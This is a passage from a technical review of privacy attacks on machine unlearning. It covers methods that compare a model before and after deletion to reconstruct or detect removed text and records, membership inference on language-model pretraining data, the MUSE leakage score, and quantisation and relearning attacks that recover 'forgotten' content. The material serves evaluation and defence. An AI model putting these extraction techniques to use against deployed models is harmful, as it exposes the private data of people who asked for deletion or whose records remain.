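A larger *w* gives more weight to the change. With *w* = 2, *q* is proportional to *p*_before² / *p*_after. Suppose the original model gives the correct word a probability of 0.2 and the retrained model gives it 0.05, while both give a more common word 0.3. An attack using only the original model would choose the common word. The combined scores are 0.8 for the correct word and 0.3 for the common one, so the combined attack chooses the correct word. It considers only words that are reasonably likely under the original model, because otherwise it might pick nonsense.

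The table shows the share of deleted passages whose second half the attack reproduced exactly, on a collection called MUSE.

| Model | Retrained version only | Original version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

Access to the retrained version more than doubled the attacker's success for Phi-1.5. For Llama2-7B, most of the leakage came from the original version, so the passages were already badly exposed before deletion.

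*TRACE* does not need the beginning of a passage, but it relies on approximate methods leaving detectable changes in the model. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word or part of a word. When an approximate method changes these lists mainly for words in the removed text, comparing the two versions of the model reveals that text's vocabulary. The attack then assembles these words into sentences that are much more probable under the original model than under the unlearned one.

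When the developer had removed eight texts at once from Llama2-7B by raising the model's loss on them, the attack recovered 95% of them in full. In a test on a smaller model, the share fell from 76% to 55% when the attacker could see only the models' output probabilities. Exact retraining resisted the attack far better, but not completely. The extra leakage under approximate unlearning therefore comes from how the method changes the model, not just from the deletion itself.

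### Exposing people who did not ask for deletion

A second version can also help an attacker identify records that are still in the training data. U-LiRA had already found that unlearning can make retained records easier to recognise in the final model alone. In the attack by Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, someone requests the deletion of some records, then queries both versions about other people's. The attack looks at

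Δ = *p*_after − *p*_before

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A network that has memorised a picture usually stays confident about it after retraining, so Δ is close to zero for retained pictures. It varies more for pictures the network has never seen. The rest works like LiRA, except that the attacker fits a single pair of bell curves to a transformed version of Δ and uses it for every picture.

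On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 retrained without 5% of its data, the attack reached a balanced accuracy of 93.9% by comparing the original and retrained models. It reached 84.2% using only the original model's confidence and 85.8% using only the retrained model's.

That gain may have little to do with the deletion. Two networks trained separately on identical data also tend to disagree more about new pictures than about memorised ones. To isolate the effect of deletion, Xue and colleagues would need to compare the original model with a second one trained on the same data. Retraining also reduced the ResNet18's accuracy on new pictures from 81% to 67%, a much larger drop than removing 5% of the data should cause, so something else probably differed between the two runs. The results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are more convincing on this point because accuracy hardly changed, yet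 the attack still improved from about 70% with one version of the model to 82% with both.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, give a simple case in which deletion certainly causes a leak. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand euros, and their company publishes the median, 40. If the person earning 60 has her salary deleted and the company takes the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 30, which is someone else's salary. Cohen and colleagues concede that an exact median offers little privacy even before the deletion.

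Their main result avoids that objection. They construct a task that a company can perform once with strong privacy protection. But if the company perfectly retrains the model after each deletion, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset.

A simpler version of the attack shows how this can happen. The company counts how many times each ID number appears in its data, divides each count by 3, and publishes how many ID numbers leave a remainder of 2. The attacker has already added many copies of every ID number, always a multiple of three, and each real person adds one more copy of their own. To check for Bob, the attacker deletes two copies of his number. Its remainder is now 2 if Bob is in the data and 1 if he is not, so the published total rises by one only if he is. The attacker then deletes a third copy and moves on to the next person.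 If the company adds a little noise to each total, the attacker can ask about many different groups of people and combine the answers. Every deletion is exact, although the task is artificial and this version requires far more fake records than real ones.

### Removed, retained or never used

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* introduces an attack called TC-UMIA, which classifies records as retained, removed or unseen. Hayes and colleagues had found it hard to distinguish removed photographs from unseen ones using only the final model. Comparing the models from before and after removal makes this easier. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for its training pictures and 0.6 for new ones. After exact retraining, a retained picture stays at 0.99, an unseen one stays near 0.6, and a removed one drops from 0.99 to about 0.6.

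TC-UMIA trains a small neural network on these two probabilities, or on their sum and difference, using one shadow model before and after unlearning. The researchers tested it on four image datasets and two text datasets, with equal numbers of removed, retained and unseen records, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. After exact retraining, the attack on a ResNet-18 correctly classified 80% of records on CIFAR-100, 59% on CINIC-10 and 92.5% on TinyImageNet. On the text datasets, it correctly classified 74% of records on SST5 and 64% on News20 when the target was Pythia-70m, a small language model. Real deletions usually cover a tiny share of the data, so a much larger share of the attack's "removed" labels would be wrong in practice.

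The next table shows TC-UMIA's F1 score for identifying the removed pictures. The score is high only if the attack finds most of them and raises few false alarms.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 79.7% | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| SISA | 85.5% | 63.7% | 96.5% |
| Sparsity | 76.7% | 59.5% | 90.2% |
| SCRUB | 70.7% | 49.3% | 85.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 67.8% | 51.9% | 78.3% |

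Two exact methods, retraining and SISA, scored higher on all three datasets than two approximate ones, SCRUB and gradient ascent (which raises the loss on the forget set). The researchers attribute this to the approximate methods leaving some removed pictures looking like retained ones. A developer who took a low score as a sign of successful deletion would therefore choose a method that had removed less.

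TC-UMIA also correctly labelled 96% of the retained CIFAR-100 pictures. An ordinary attack correctly labelled 82% with the original model and more than 90% with the retrained one. These figures probably overstate the danger to people whose data stays in the model, because they do not count unseen pictures that the attacks wrongly labelled as retained. TC-UMIA's F1 score for retained pictures was 81%. If that score comes from the same runs as the 96%, about three in ten of its "retained" labels were wrong.

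### Removed influence and secret former presence

As in the clinic example, a successful two-version attack is not evidence that deletion failed, because the attacker also uses the old model, which depended on the record. In the regression example, the insurer deleted its customer's record perfectly and still revealed her illnesses.

A failed attack does not show that a record was deleted. If a company ignores a deletion request and keeps using the old model, the two versions are identical, so an attack that compares them detects no difference. The record still influences the model as much as before, and the comparison does not reveal that its owner asked for deletion.

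Testing whether a record's influence is gone is different from testing whether its former presence stays secret. To test for remaining influence, a tester compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the record, or attacks the unlearned model alone. Attacks that compare the model before and after removal test whether the record's former presence stays secret. They can also help compare unlearning methods if the tester runs them on a retrained model too, as in the *TRACE* experiments. If an attack scores higher with the unlearned model than with the retrained one, that is a sign that the unlearning method reveals more than deletion has to.

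Someone who objects to a company profiting from her photographs may care only about removing their influence on the model. A patient has more reason to care about secrecy if her presence in a dataset would reveal a diagnosis. A deletion request can make her presence easier to detect, because an attacker may be able to compare the model before and after removal.

Formal definitions of unlearning differ on the same point. Perfect retraining satisfies most of the definitions that Cohen and colleagues survey. Garg and colleagues' stricter definition requires that everything other people see look as if the person had never contributed. This rules out even a public notice board where people can delete their messages, because others may read a message before its author deletes it. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a definition that protects the people whose data remains. It requires that an attacker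 who requests deletions learn no more about those people than the original model and the deleted records already reveal.

### Making the comparison harder

The most direct defence is to stop outsiders from getting both versions. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that taking the old model offline as soon as the new one is ready prevents the comparison. But a developer cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded or answers they have saved. An attacker who has only saved answers can no longer query the old model about someone they decide to target later.

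Another option is to delete records in batches. If an insurer removes several customers at once, the regression formula becomes

*C*(*θ*_before − *θ*_after) = Σ (*y_j* − *x_jᵀθ*_after) *x_j*

where the sum runs over the removed customers. The attacker gets a weighted mixture of their records instead of a single one. Chen and colleagues measured the benefit on Insta-NY with logistic regression. Deleting ten of 5,000 records together lowered the attack's AUC from 0.972 to 0.842. In a separate test, they deleted ten records and added ten new ones, and the AUC was 0.940. That is hard to explain, because the extra changes should have made the attack harder.

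Batching removals did not help against TC-UMIA, whose accuracy rose with the size of the forget set. This is probably because a network that has memorised its training pictures loses confidence in each removed picture, however many others are removed with it. Batching works better when each record has only a small effect that the others can hide. It also helped somewhat against *TRACE*, which recovered 71% of texts in full when the developer removed 128 at once, compared with 95% when the developer removed eight. However, batching delays some removals, and the GDPR limits how long a developer can wait.

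A developer can also publish less information with each answer. Giving only the probability of the top class barely affected the attack of Chen and colleagues, but giving only the predicted label reduced its AUC on Insta-NY from about 0.97 to 0.55. Removing one record rarely changes the label that a logistic regression model predicts for it. But an overfitted network may classify all its training pictures correctly and only two thirds of new ones, so its predicted labels change for many removed pictures. Tests of TC-UMIA on a small image network after exact retraining show this difference.

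| Defence | Attack accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Model accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack accuracy, CINIC-10 | Model accuracy, CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% | 77.2% | 55.6% |
| Labels only | 53.3% | 68.0% | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% | 58.4% | 54.9% |
| Differential privacy, *ε* = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Differential privacy, *ε* = 2 | 33.7% | 47.0% | 34.9% | 40.1% |

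Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual pictures. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* considers it the best compromise. On CINIC-10, dropout lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the attack was still right far more often than the 33% expected from guessing.

Stopping training early also limits memorisation. In Xue and colleagues' SVHN experiments, stopping one network after 10 passes through the data instead of 200 reduced the attack's balanced accuracy from 82% to 63%, while the model's accuracy fell from about 92% to 88%. They write that early stopping strikes a poor balance between privacy and accuracy, but their SVHN results look more favourable.

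Differential privacy brought TC-UMIA close to guessing but made the models much less accurate. It did the same in experiments by Xue and colleagues, who describe the resulting models as possibly unusable. It is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee, and Gao and colleagues show that with strong settings it prevents all the attacks they study. With weak settings, it guarantees little protection. At *ε* = 4.64, one of the settings that Chen and colleagues tried, a single record may change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 100. Their attack still failed, but a better one might succeed.

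The guarantee is also weaker for retained records than for removed ones. If a company trains each version separately with the same *ε*, a record deleted after the first version has influenced only that version, so the total privacy loss for its owner is at most *ε*. A retained record has influenced both versions, so the limit is 2*ε*, and after *k* versions it is *kε*. People whose records remain therefore lose some protection each time the company retrains to delete someone else's. The company can prevent this by adding more noise to every version, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this greatly reduces accuracy for some tasks.

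## Tests on language models

Per-example attacks work well on image classifiers trained for many passes on a small dataset, if the tester can train dozens of similar models. Large language models meet neither condition. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was trained on about four trillion tokens, so a 1,000-token article is one four-billionth of its data. Training typically passes over such an article once or a few times. To get a retrained model for comparison, a tester would have to repeat the whole run. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) write in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that this was beyond their computing budget, even for a model this small.

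Removing a text is also less clearly defined. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that natural language is full of repeats and near-copies, so a text that was never in the training data may still overlap heavily with it. If a newspaper has one article deleted from the training data, a retrained model may still complete the article's best-known sentence because other websites quoted it.

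The tests on PaLM 2 and WikiText-103 avoided most of these problems because the researchers removed text they had just trained the model on. Text from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from web pages and books, is much harder to detect.

### Membership attacks on pretraining data

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA at a scale for which few other researchers have the computing power. They trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each on a random half of a pool of web text, so the members and held-out texts came from the same distribution. Each attack used 128 shadow models. In the main experiment, each model trained on its data once, with 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently.

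| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

When models saw their training data only once, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7. More shadow models would hardly have helped, because going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC on the 140-million-parameter model by only 0.2%. Repeating the training data raised it much more. On a 44-million-parameter model, the attack had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same total amount of training.

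The attack's predictions for individual texts were also unstable. For many members, the chance of a correct prediction was close to 50%, and the prediction could change with the order of the training data. Even among the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be members, 287 were not members.

Banaei and colleagues measured how one exposure to a document affects a model. Ai2 has published everything needed to repeat a late, 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all real text, with similar sources, lengths and difficulty. They flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to insert, then repeated the stage with the chosen documents replacing some of the original text. Ai2's own model had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it served as an almost ideal retrained model.

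The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. One document in each pair was inserted into the training data once, and the other was held out. Training on a document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with its held-out partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the size of the difference varied widely. The next table shows how well attacks did with different comparison models. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a whole group was in the training data, at the 5% significance level.

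| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a group |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of several attacks) | 0.566 | not reported |
| Public version from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Ai2's run with a different data order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Ai2's run with the same data order | 0.767 | 13 |

With the best comparison model, the attack identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. A deletion test on one such document would therefore have a very weak positive control, because the attack would miss the document more than 90% of the time even before deletion.

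A group of documents is much easier to test than a single document. A publisher who wants a few dozen articles deleted could get a meaningful answer if similar unused articles exist and the developer has a close comparison model. But approximate unlearning is supposed to make models like the two closest ones in the table unnecessary. The public earlier version is free, but a test that uses it requires 87 pairs.

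The attack's success also depended on the type of document. With a separate cut-off for each source, it found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers from arXiv. The share of arXiv papers it found rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These figures are rough because each cut-off depended on only one or two held-out papers.

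A trace can also fade without any unlearning. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage retained at most 21% of their initial effect at the end. *Hubble* (2025) describes a set of models trained with texts inserted up to 256 times. When the researchers inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. A tester should therefore run the positive control on the finished model just before unlearning. A tester who relies on an attack that worked halfway through training could mistake ordinary forgetting for successful deletion.

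### Attacks that never consult the model

Many published attacks on language models look far more successful than these results suggest, because the members and non-members they were tested on differed in ways unrelated to training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested this with attacks that use only the text, not the model. These blind attacks beat the best published result on all eight datasets it examined. Four of the datasets are below.

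| Members and non-members | False positive rate | Best published attack finds | Blind attack finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and after 2023 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Two separately collected sets of Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers from before March 2023 and from that month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers from February and March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

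For the Wikipedia pages, known as WikiMIA, the blind attack was a simple classifier based on which words a page contains. Checking whether a page mentioned a date from 2023 or later was enough to beat the published attack. For the third dataset, Das and colleagues labelled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. Even a one-month difference in date could show in the text. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a marker for a conference with a deadline that month.

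Mismatched texts are especially harmful in a deletion test because they also undermine the positive control, which checks that the attack can detect the texts before unlearning. Suppose a developer removes news articles from 2022 and uses articles from 2024 as the held-out set. An attack that distinguishes texts by date will score well before unlearning, so it will seem able to detect the removed articles. It will score just as well afterwards, and the tester will conclude that unlearning failed. If unlearning damages the model so much that the attack's score drops, the tester may conclude that it succeeded. Testing a model retrained without the 2022 articles would expose the error, because the attack would score well on that model too.

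Topic and format can mislead in the same way. In one of Banaei and colleagues' comparisons, the inserted papers were in LaTeX, a typesetting format, while the texts paired with them were taken from PDF files. Ai2's model had trained on neither group, yet its scores separated them with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers scored both groups in the same format, the AUC fell to just under 0.5.

Training a model on some arXiv papers also raised the probability it assigned to other arXiv papers, and this increase was larger than the extra increase from training on a particular paper. Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with groups of 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data, and the test wrongly reported that the papers were in the training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers would not have fixed this, because every paper shared the same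 bias.

A matching held-out set is difficult to build after training, because removing held-out texts that overlap with the training data makes the two groups different. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a saved copy of a model from partway through training. Developers shuffle the data beforehand, so texts used before and after that point come from the same distribution, and only the earlier ones are members of the saved copy's training set. The researchers first confirmed that blind attacks failed on this split, with AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505.

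They then tried six published attacks on five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. The standard error was about 0.013, so the test could have missed a small effect, such as the AUCs of 0.517 to 0.566 that Banaei and colleagues found for similar attacks on a larger sample. Either way, these attacks are far too weak to check whether a developer has deleted one web page.

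### The privacy-leakage score of MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced *MUSE*, a widely used benchmark for unlearning in language models. It avoids the weak signal by fine-tuning a model on the texts to be removed later. For the news test, they trained Llama 2 7B for five passes on BBC articles published after the model's release. They split the articles at random into forget, retain and held-out sets, which avoids differences in date or topic. Because fine-tuning takes little compute, they could also produce a retrained model by fine-tuning a fresh copy on the retain set alone.

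The benchmark's privacy test uses an attack called Min-K% Prob:

1. For each text, take the small share of tokens that the model found least likely.
2. Average −log *p* over those tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each. A low average means that even the most surprising words hardly surprised the model, which is a sign of membership.
3. Compute the AUC, here the chance that a random removed text has a higher average than a random held-out one.
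4. Do the same on the retrained model and compute

   PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

This AUC is reversed from the usual one. A value near 0 means that almost all the removed texts are less surprising than the held-out ones, and a value near 1 means that they are more surprising. The attack can identify the removed texts almost perfectly in either case. A negative PrivLeak score therefore means that the method removed too little, a positive score means that it went too far, and zero means that it matches retraining.

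On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.02 would therefore score (0.02 − 0.47)/0.47, or −96%, and one with an AUC of 0.97 would score +106%. The original model, which is the positive control, scored −99.8%. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.001, which is close to the strongest result possible.

The table shows the results for news. GA (gradient ascent) raises the loss on the forget set. NPO does so more gently, because its effect weakens as a text becomes less probable. "Retain training" means the method also trains on retained texts, and "retain matching" means it keeps the model's predictions on them close to the original's. The task vector method trains a copy further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in parameters. WHP, short for "Who's Harry Potter", does something similar with the predictions instead of the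 parameters. The last three columns give scores from 0 to 100 for how much the model's continuations and answers overlap with the correct text.

| Model | PrivLeak | Continuing removed articles | Questions on removed articles | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8% | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0% | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| GA | 5.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GA, retain training | 108.1% | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
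| GA, retain matching | −96.1% | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 24.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO, retain training | 105.8% | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO, retain matching | −95.8% | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | −99.8% | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| WHP | 109.6% | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |

GA has by far the best privacy score, but its model can no longer answer any questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. A model that responds to everything with nonsense assigns about the same probability to removed and held-out articles, so the attack fails. Every method that left a working model scored more than 95 percentage points above or below the target of zero.

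In a second test, on the Harry Potter books, the original model scored −57.5%. The scores closest to zero were −24.3% for NPO and −25.0% for GA, and both methods again left the model unusable.

The score is less precise than these percentages suggest. Lee and colleagues count anything between −5% and 5% as a pass. When the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.5, at which the attack is no better than guessing, scores 6.4% and fails. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary a lot between random samples of texts, so a difference of a few percentage points between methods may be noise. Min-K% Prob is also a population attack, so opposite errors on different texts can cancel out and leave a score near zero.

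Later papers have kept the benchmark but do not all use the same formula. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) prints it with the unlearned model's AUC as the divisor, which would turn the +106% in the example above into +52%. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports −99.81% and −57.34% for the original models, almost the same as in 2024, so at least the original models' scores are reproducible.

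*OpenUnlearning* (2025) compares nine unlearning algorithms, some newer than those MUSE tested, on three benchmarks. SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and RMU (which disrupts a model's internal response to the forget set) performed strongly, but the rankings changed easily. The study also assessed 16 measures of unlearning and found two particularly reliable, Extraction Strength and Exact Memorization. Both measure how much of a text the model can reproduce, rather than whether an attack can detect membership.

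### Prompting for the removed text

The simplest recovery test prompts the model with the beginning of a removed document and compares its continuation with the real one. A related test uses questions whose answers appear only in the document. Successful unlearning should not reduce either score to zero, because some phrases are predictable and some answers are easy to guess. In MUSE, a model retrained without the removed news articles still scored 20.8 for continuations and 33.1 for answers.

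Only the part of a score above the retrained model's is evidence that something remains. The original model's continuations scored 37.6 points above the retrained model's. GA with retain matching reduced this gap to 6.6 points, about 18% of its original size, but left 56% of the gap for questions. The difference was even larger for NPO with retain training. Its continuations scored 1.2, far below the retrained model's, while its answers kept about 70% of the gap. A tester who only asked for continuations would have concluded that the articles were gone. The low continuation score was also suspicious, since avoiding even ordinary phrases may be a sign that a model was made to forget the article.

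Continuation tests also miss weak traces of training data. In the *Hubble* experiments, passages that appeared four times in the training data had measurably lower loss in an 8-billion-parameter model than in a matching model trained without them. The continuation test showed a difference only at 16 copies. Hayes and colleagues found a larger gap between the two kinds of test. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, but the researchers could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. Even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

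The result also depends on how much the tester already knows. *Hubble* reports accuracy close to 100% for biographies that appeared 16 times in the training data when the model was given most of the biography and had to supply a missing detail. Accuracy was much lower when the model was given only the person's name. A model may also memorise one fact from a document and not another, so its failure to state someone's occupation is only weak evidence that it has not memorised their email address.

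### Brief further training

Another test is to train the unlearned model briefly on text related to the removed documents and check whether the removed content returns. If unlearning only suppressed the content, a little training may be enough to bring it back. However, a model that was never trained on the documents can also learn some of that content from the related text.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, addresses this by keeping the test questions out of the further training and by giving the same amount of training to a control model that learned only from the retain set. If the unlearned model recovers consistently faster than the control, that is evidence of leftover information. High accuracy after unlimited training does not count as evidence, since the control might reach it too.

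Suppose extra training raises the share of questions an unlearned model answers from 30% to 60%, and the same training raises the control's share from 30% to 55%. Ordinary learning then accounts for 25 points of the unlearned model's 30-point gain, and only the other 5 could reflect removed content coming back. Mandal and Gottwald's relearning attack on image generators used the same kind of control.

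As with those image generators, a slow recovery may only mean that unlearning damaged the model, so the tester should check how fast the model learns something unrelated.

### Lower numerical precision

Developers often *quantise* a language model before releasing it, rounding its parameters to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues found that quantisation can undo unlearning. They tested GA and NPO on the MUSE texts, with and without safeguards for the model's other abilities. The models unlearned with safeguards retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before quantisation, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits per parameter, which allows about 16 different values. In one case on the Harry Potter books, the share rose from 13% to 89%.

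The cause is that these methods barely change the parameters. A simple way to quantise a group of parameters is

*Q*(*w*) = Δ × round(*w*/Δ), with Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of bits and max|*w*| is the largest absolute value in the group. If the largest value is 0.8, the step Δ is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a parameter from 0.312 to 0.302. At 4 bits, both values become 0.3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they become 0.3125 and 0.3, so it survives. When this happens to most parameters, the quantised unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantised original.

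Zhang and colleagues measured their percentages from zero rather than from the score of a model that never saw the texts. On MUSE's tests, such a retrained model scores between 14% and 52% of what the original model does, depending on the collection and on whether the test asks for continuations or answers. The 21% at full precision might therefore mean that the models retained almost nothing specific to the texts, or even that the methods had removed too much. The 83% is well above this range, so content from the removed texts had clearly returned.

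Quantisation rounds the model's parameters, so unlike further training, it cannot add information about the removed documents. If the score rises well above the retrained model's after quantisation, the information must already have been in the parameters. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantisation one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, because it needs neither special prompts nor access to the training process.

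Larger changes to the parameters survive rounding better but can do more damage to the model. Zhang and colleagues tried larger updates to only the parts of the model most involved in the removed text, which helped, but the results depended heavily on the settings. GA without safeguards appears to forget almost completely even at 4 bits, but *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* attributes such results to methods that badly degrade the model.

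Several papers from 2026 report better compromises. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reports that its method kept memorisation low at 4 bits on both MUSE collections. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* aims for parameter settings where small disturbances hardly affect forgetting, and reports much more robust results on MUSE with similar performance on other tasks. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit model needs to test that version rather than the full-precision one.

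### Which null results carry information

A null result is most informative for text that a model learned in fine-tuning. In MUSE's news test, the attack identifies the removed articles almost perfectly before unlearning, the held-out articles are comparable to them, and retraining a model for comparison is practical. If an unlearned model matched the retrained one, still answered questions about retained articles, and passed again after being quantized to 4 bits, that would be good evidence that little remains for this attack to detect. None of the eight methods in the original study came close. Success would be weak evidence about pretraining text, which the model learns under very different conditions.

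A null result on pretraining text can be informative if the tester has a close comparison model and matched held-out texts, and if the target is a group of documents, text that appeared many times, or short, formulaic posts. It provides almost no information about a single ordinary article that appeared once. Attacks without a comparison model perform at or near chance on such articles even before any attempt to remove them, so a developer who had deleted nothing could run one and truthfully report that it found no trace of the article.

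A model's failure to continue a text is also weak evidence of unlearning unless the original model could produce that text. *Hubble*'s 8-billion-parameter model often could not reproduce texts that appeared fewer than about 16 times in its training data.

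## What a failed attack can prove

If an unlearning procedure is exact, no attack on the finished model can distinguish it from a retrained one. But a failed attack does not prove that the unlearning was exact. The attack may have failed because the records are gone, or because the tester looked for the wrong kind of trace, which is Sun and colleagues' objection to attacks fitted only to ordinary members. Hayes and colleagues write that when an attack is far from optimal, its failure reveals little about the unlearning.

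### The best possible attack

Only the failure of the best possible attack would show that unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also underlies LiRA, identifies that attack. For a model with parameters *θ*, it computes

Λ(*θ*) = *p*(*θ* | trained on the record, then unlearned) / *p*(*θ* | never trained on the record)

and answers "removed" when the ratio is above a cut-off. No other test has a higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate. If even this test did no better than guessing at every cut-off, the ratio would be 1 for practically every model, so the distributions would be the same.

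For some simple systems, researchers can calculate how well the best possible attack does. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) derives a formula for published averages. Suppose a clinic publishes the average age of 100 patients, drawn from a population with a mean age of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 years. A 90-year-old patient raises the expected average by 0.4 years, but the average of 100 random patients has a standard deviation of about two years. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker who knows the population but not the other patients can detect the 90-year-old at most about 1.7% of the time. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives a similar formula for a case where training on a record shrinks its loss by a known factor. In that case, the best test is a cut-off on the loss.

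If this clinic ignored a deletion request and left the 90-year-old's data in the average, the best attack would still miss her about 98% of the time. An attack must therefore count as having failed only if it does no better than guessing over many models, not if it misses a record in one.

Nobody can compute the ratio for a neural network, because nobody can write down either distribution. Testers also have too few shadow models to estimate the distributions from examples. They usually have a few hundred at most, while even LeNet5, a small network for recognising digits, has 61,706 parameters. Carlini and colleagues call the exact test intractable. LiRA and U-LiRA approximate it using only the probability of the correct class, so they will miss a trace that shows up only in the model's other outputs or its internal workings.

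### What zero detections rule out

Suppose a tester attacks 200 removed records and detects none. If the attack's true detection rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attack detects at most 1.5% of such records. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 records. Someone who asks a company to delete a single photograph learns almost nothing from one failed attack, because the limit for one record is 95%.

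Even a true positive rate of 1.5% may not be reassuring. If the attack's false positive rate is 0.1%, a removed record would be 15 times as likely as an unused one to be labelled a member.

The calculation also treats the 200 records as independent, although they all come from one model and one unlearning run. Hayes and colleagues found that the order of the training data alone could decide whether U-LiRA detected a photograph, so a limit from one run may not apply to the next deletion.

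Above all, the limit applies only to the attack the tester ran. A tester who tried only the loss attack on Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier could have calculated a correct upper limit for that attack and still badly underestimated how exposed the records were to LiRA. Tests with planted records can have much smaller error rates, but those rates apply only to the planted trace.

### Turning detection rates into a lower limit

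In certified removal, *ε* and *δ* limit how much more likely unlearning can be than retraining to produce a model from any given set. Now take the set of models for which an attack answers "removed". Unlearning produces one of these with a probability equal to the attack's true positive rate (TPR), and retraining does so with a probability equal to its false positive rate (FPR). Therefore

TPR ≤ *e^ε* × FPR + *δ*

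and, after rearranging,

*ε* ≥ ln((TPR − *δ*) / FPR)

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 1%, roughly what RULI achieved against NegGrad+ on vulnerable photographs. If *δ* is 0, *ε* is at least ln 20, or 3.0. A developer who had claimed an *ε* of 1 would be wrong, because an *ε* of 1 would allow a true positive rate of at most 2.7% at that false positive rate.

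With real data, the tester also has to allow for chance. If the rates come from 40 detections among 200 removed records and 2 false alarms among 200 unused ones, the true positive rate could plausibly be as low as 14.7% and the false positive rate as high as 3.6%. The lower limit on *ε* then drops from 3.0 to about 1.4.

A failed attack puts no upper limit on *ε*. If both rates are 1%, the formula gives *ε* ≥ 0, which is true of every procedure. Testing more records does not help, because it only shows more precisely that this attack's two rates are equal. A model that still responds to a secret trigger could pass a loss attack on any number of ordinary photographs, and its *ε* could still be very large.

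*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* uses the same reasoning to look for false claims about unlearning:

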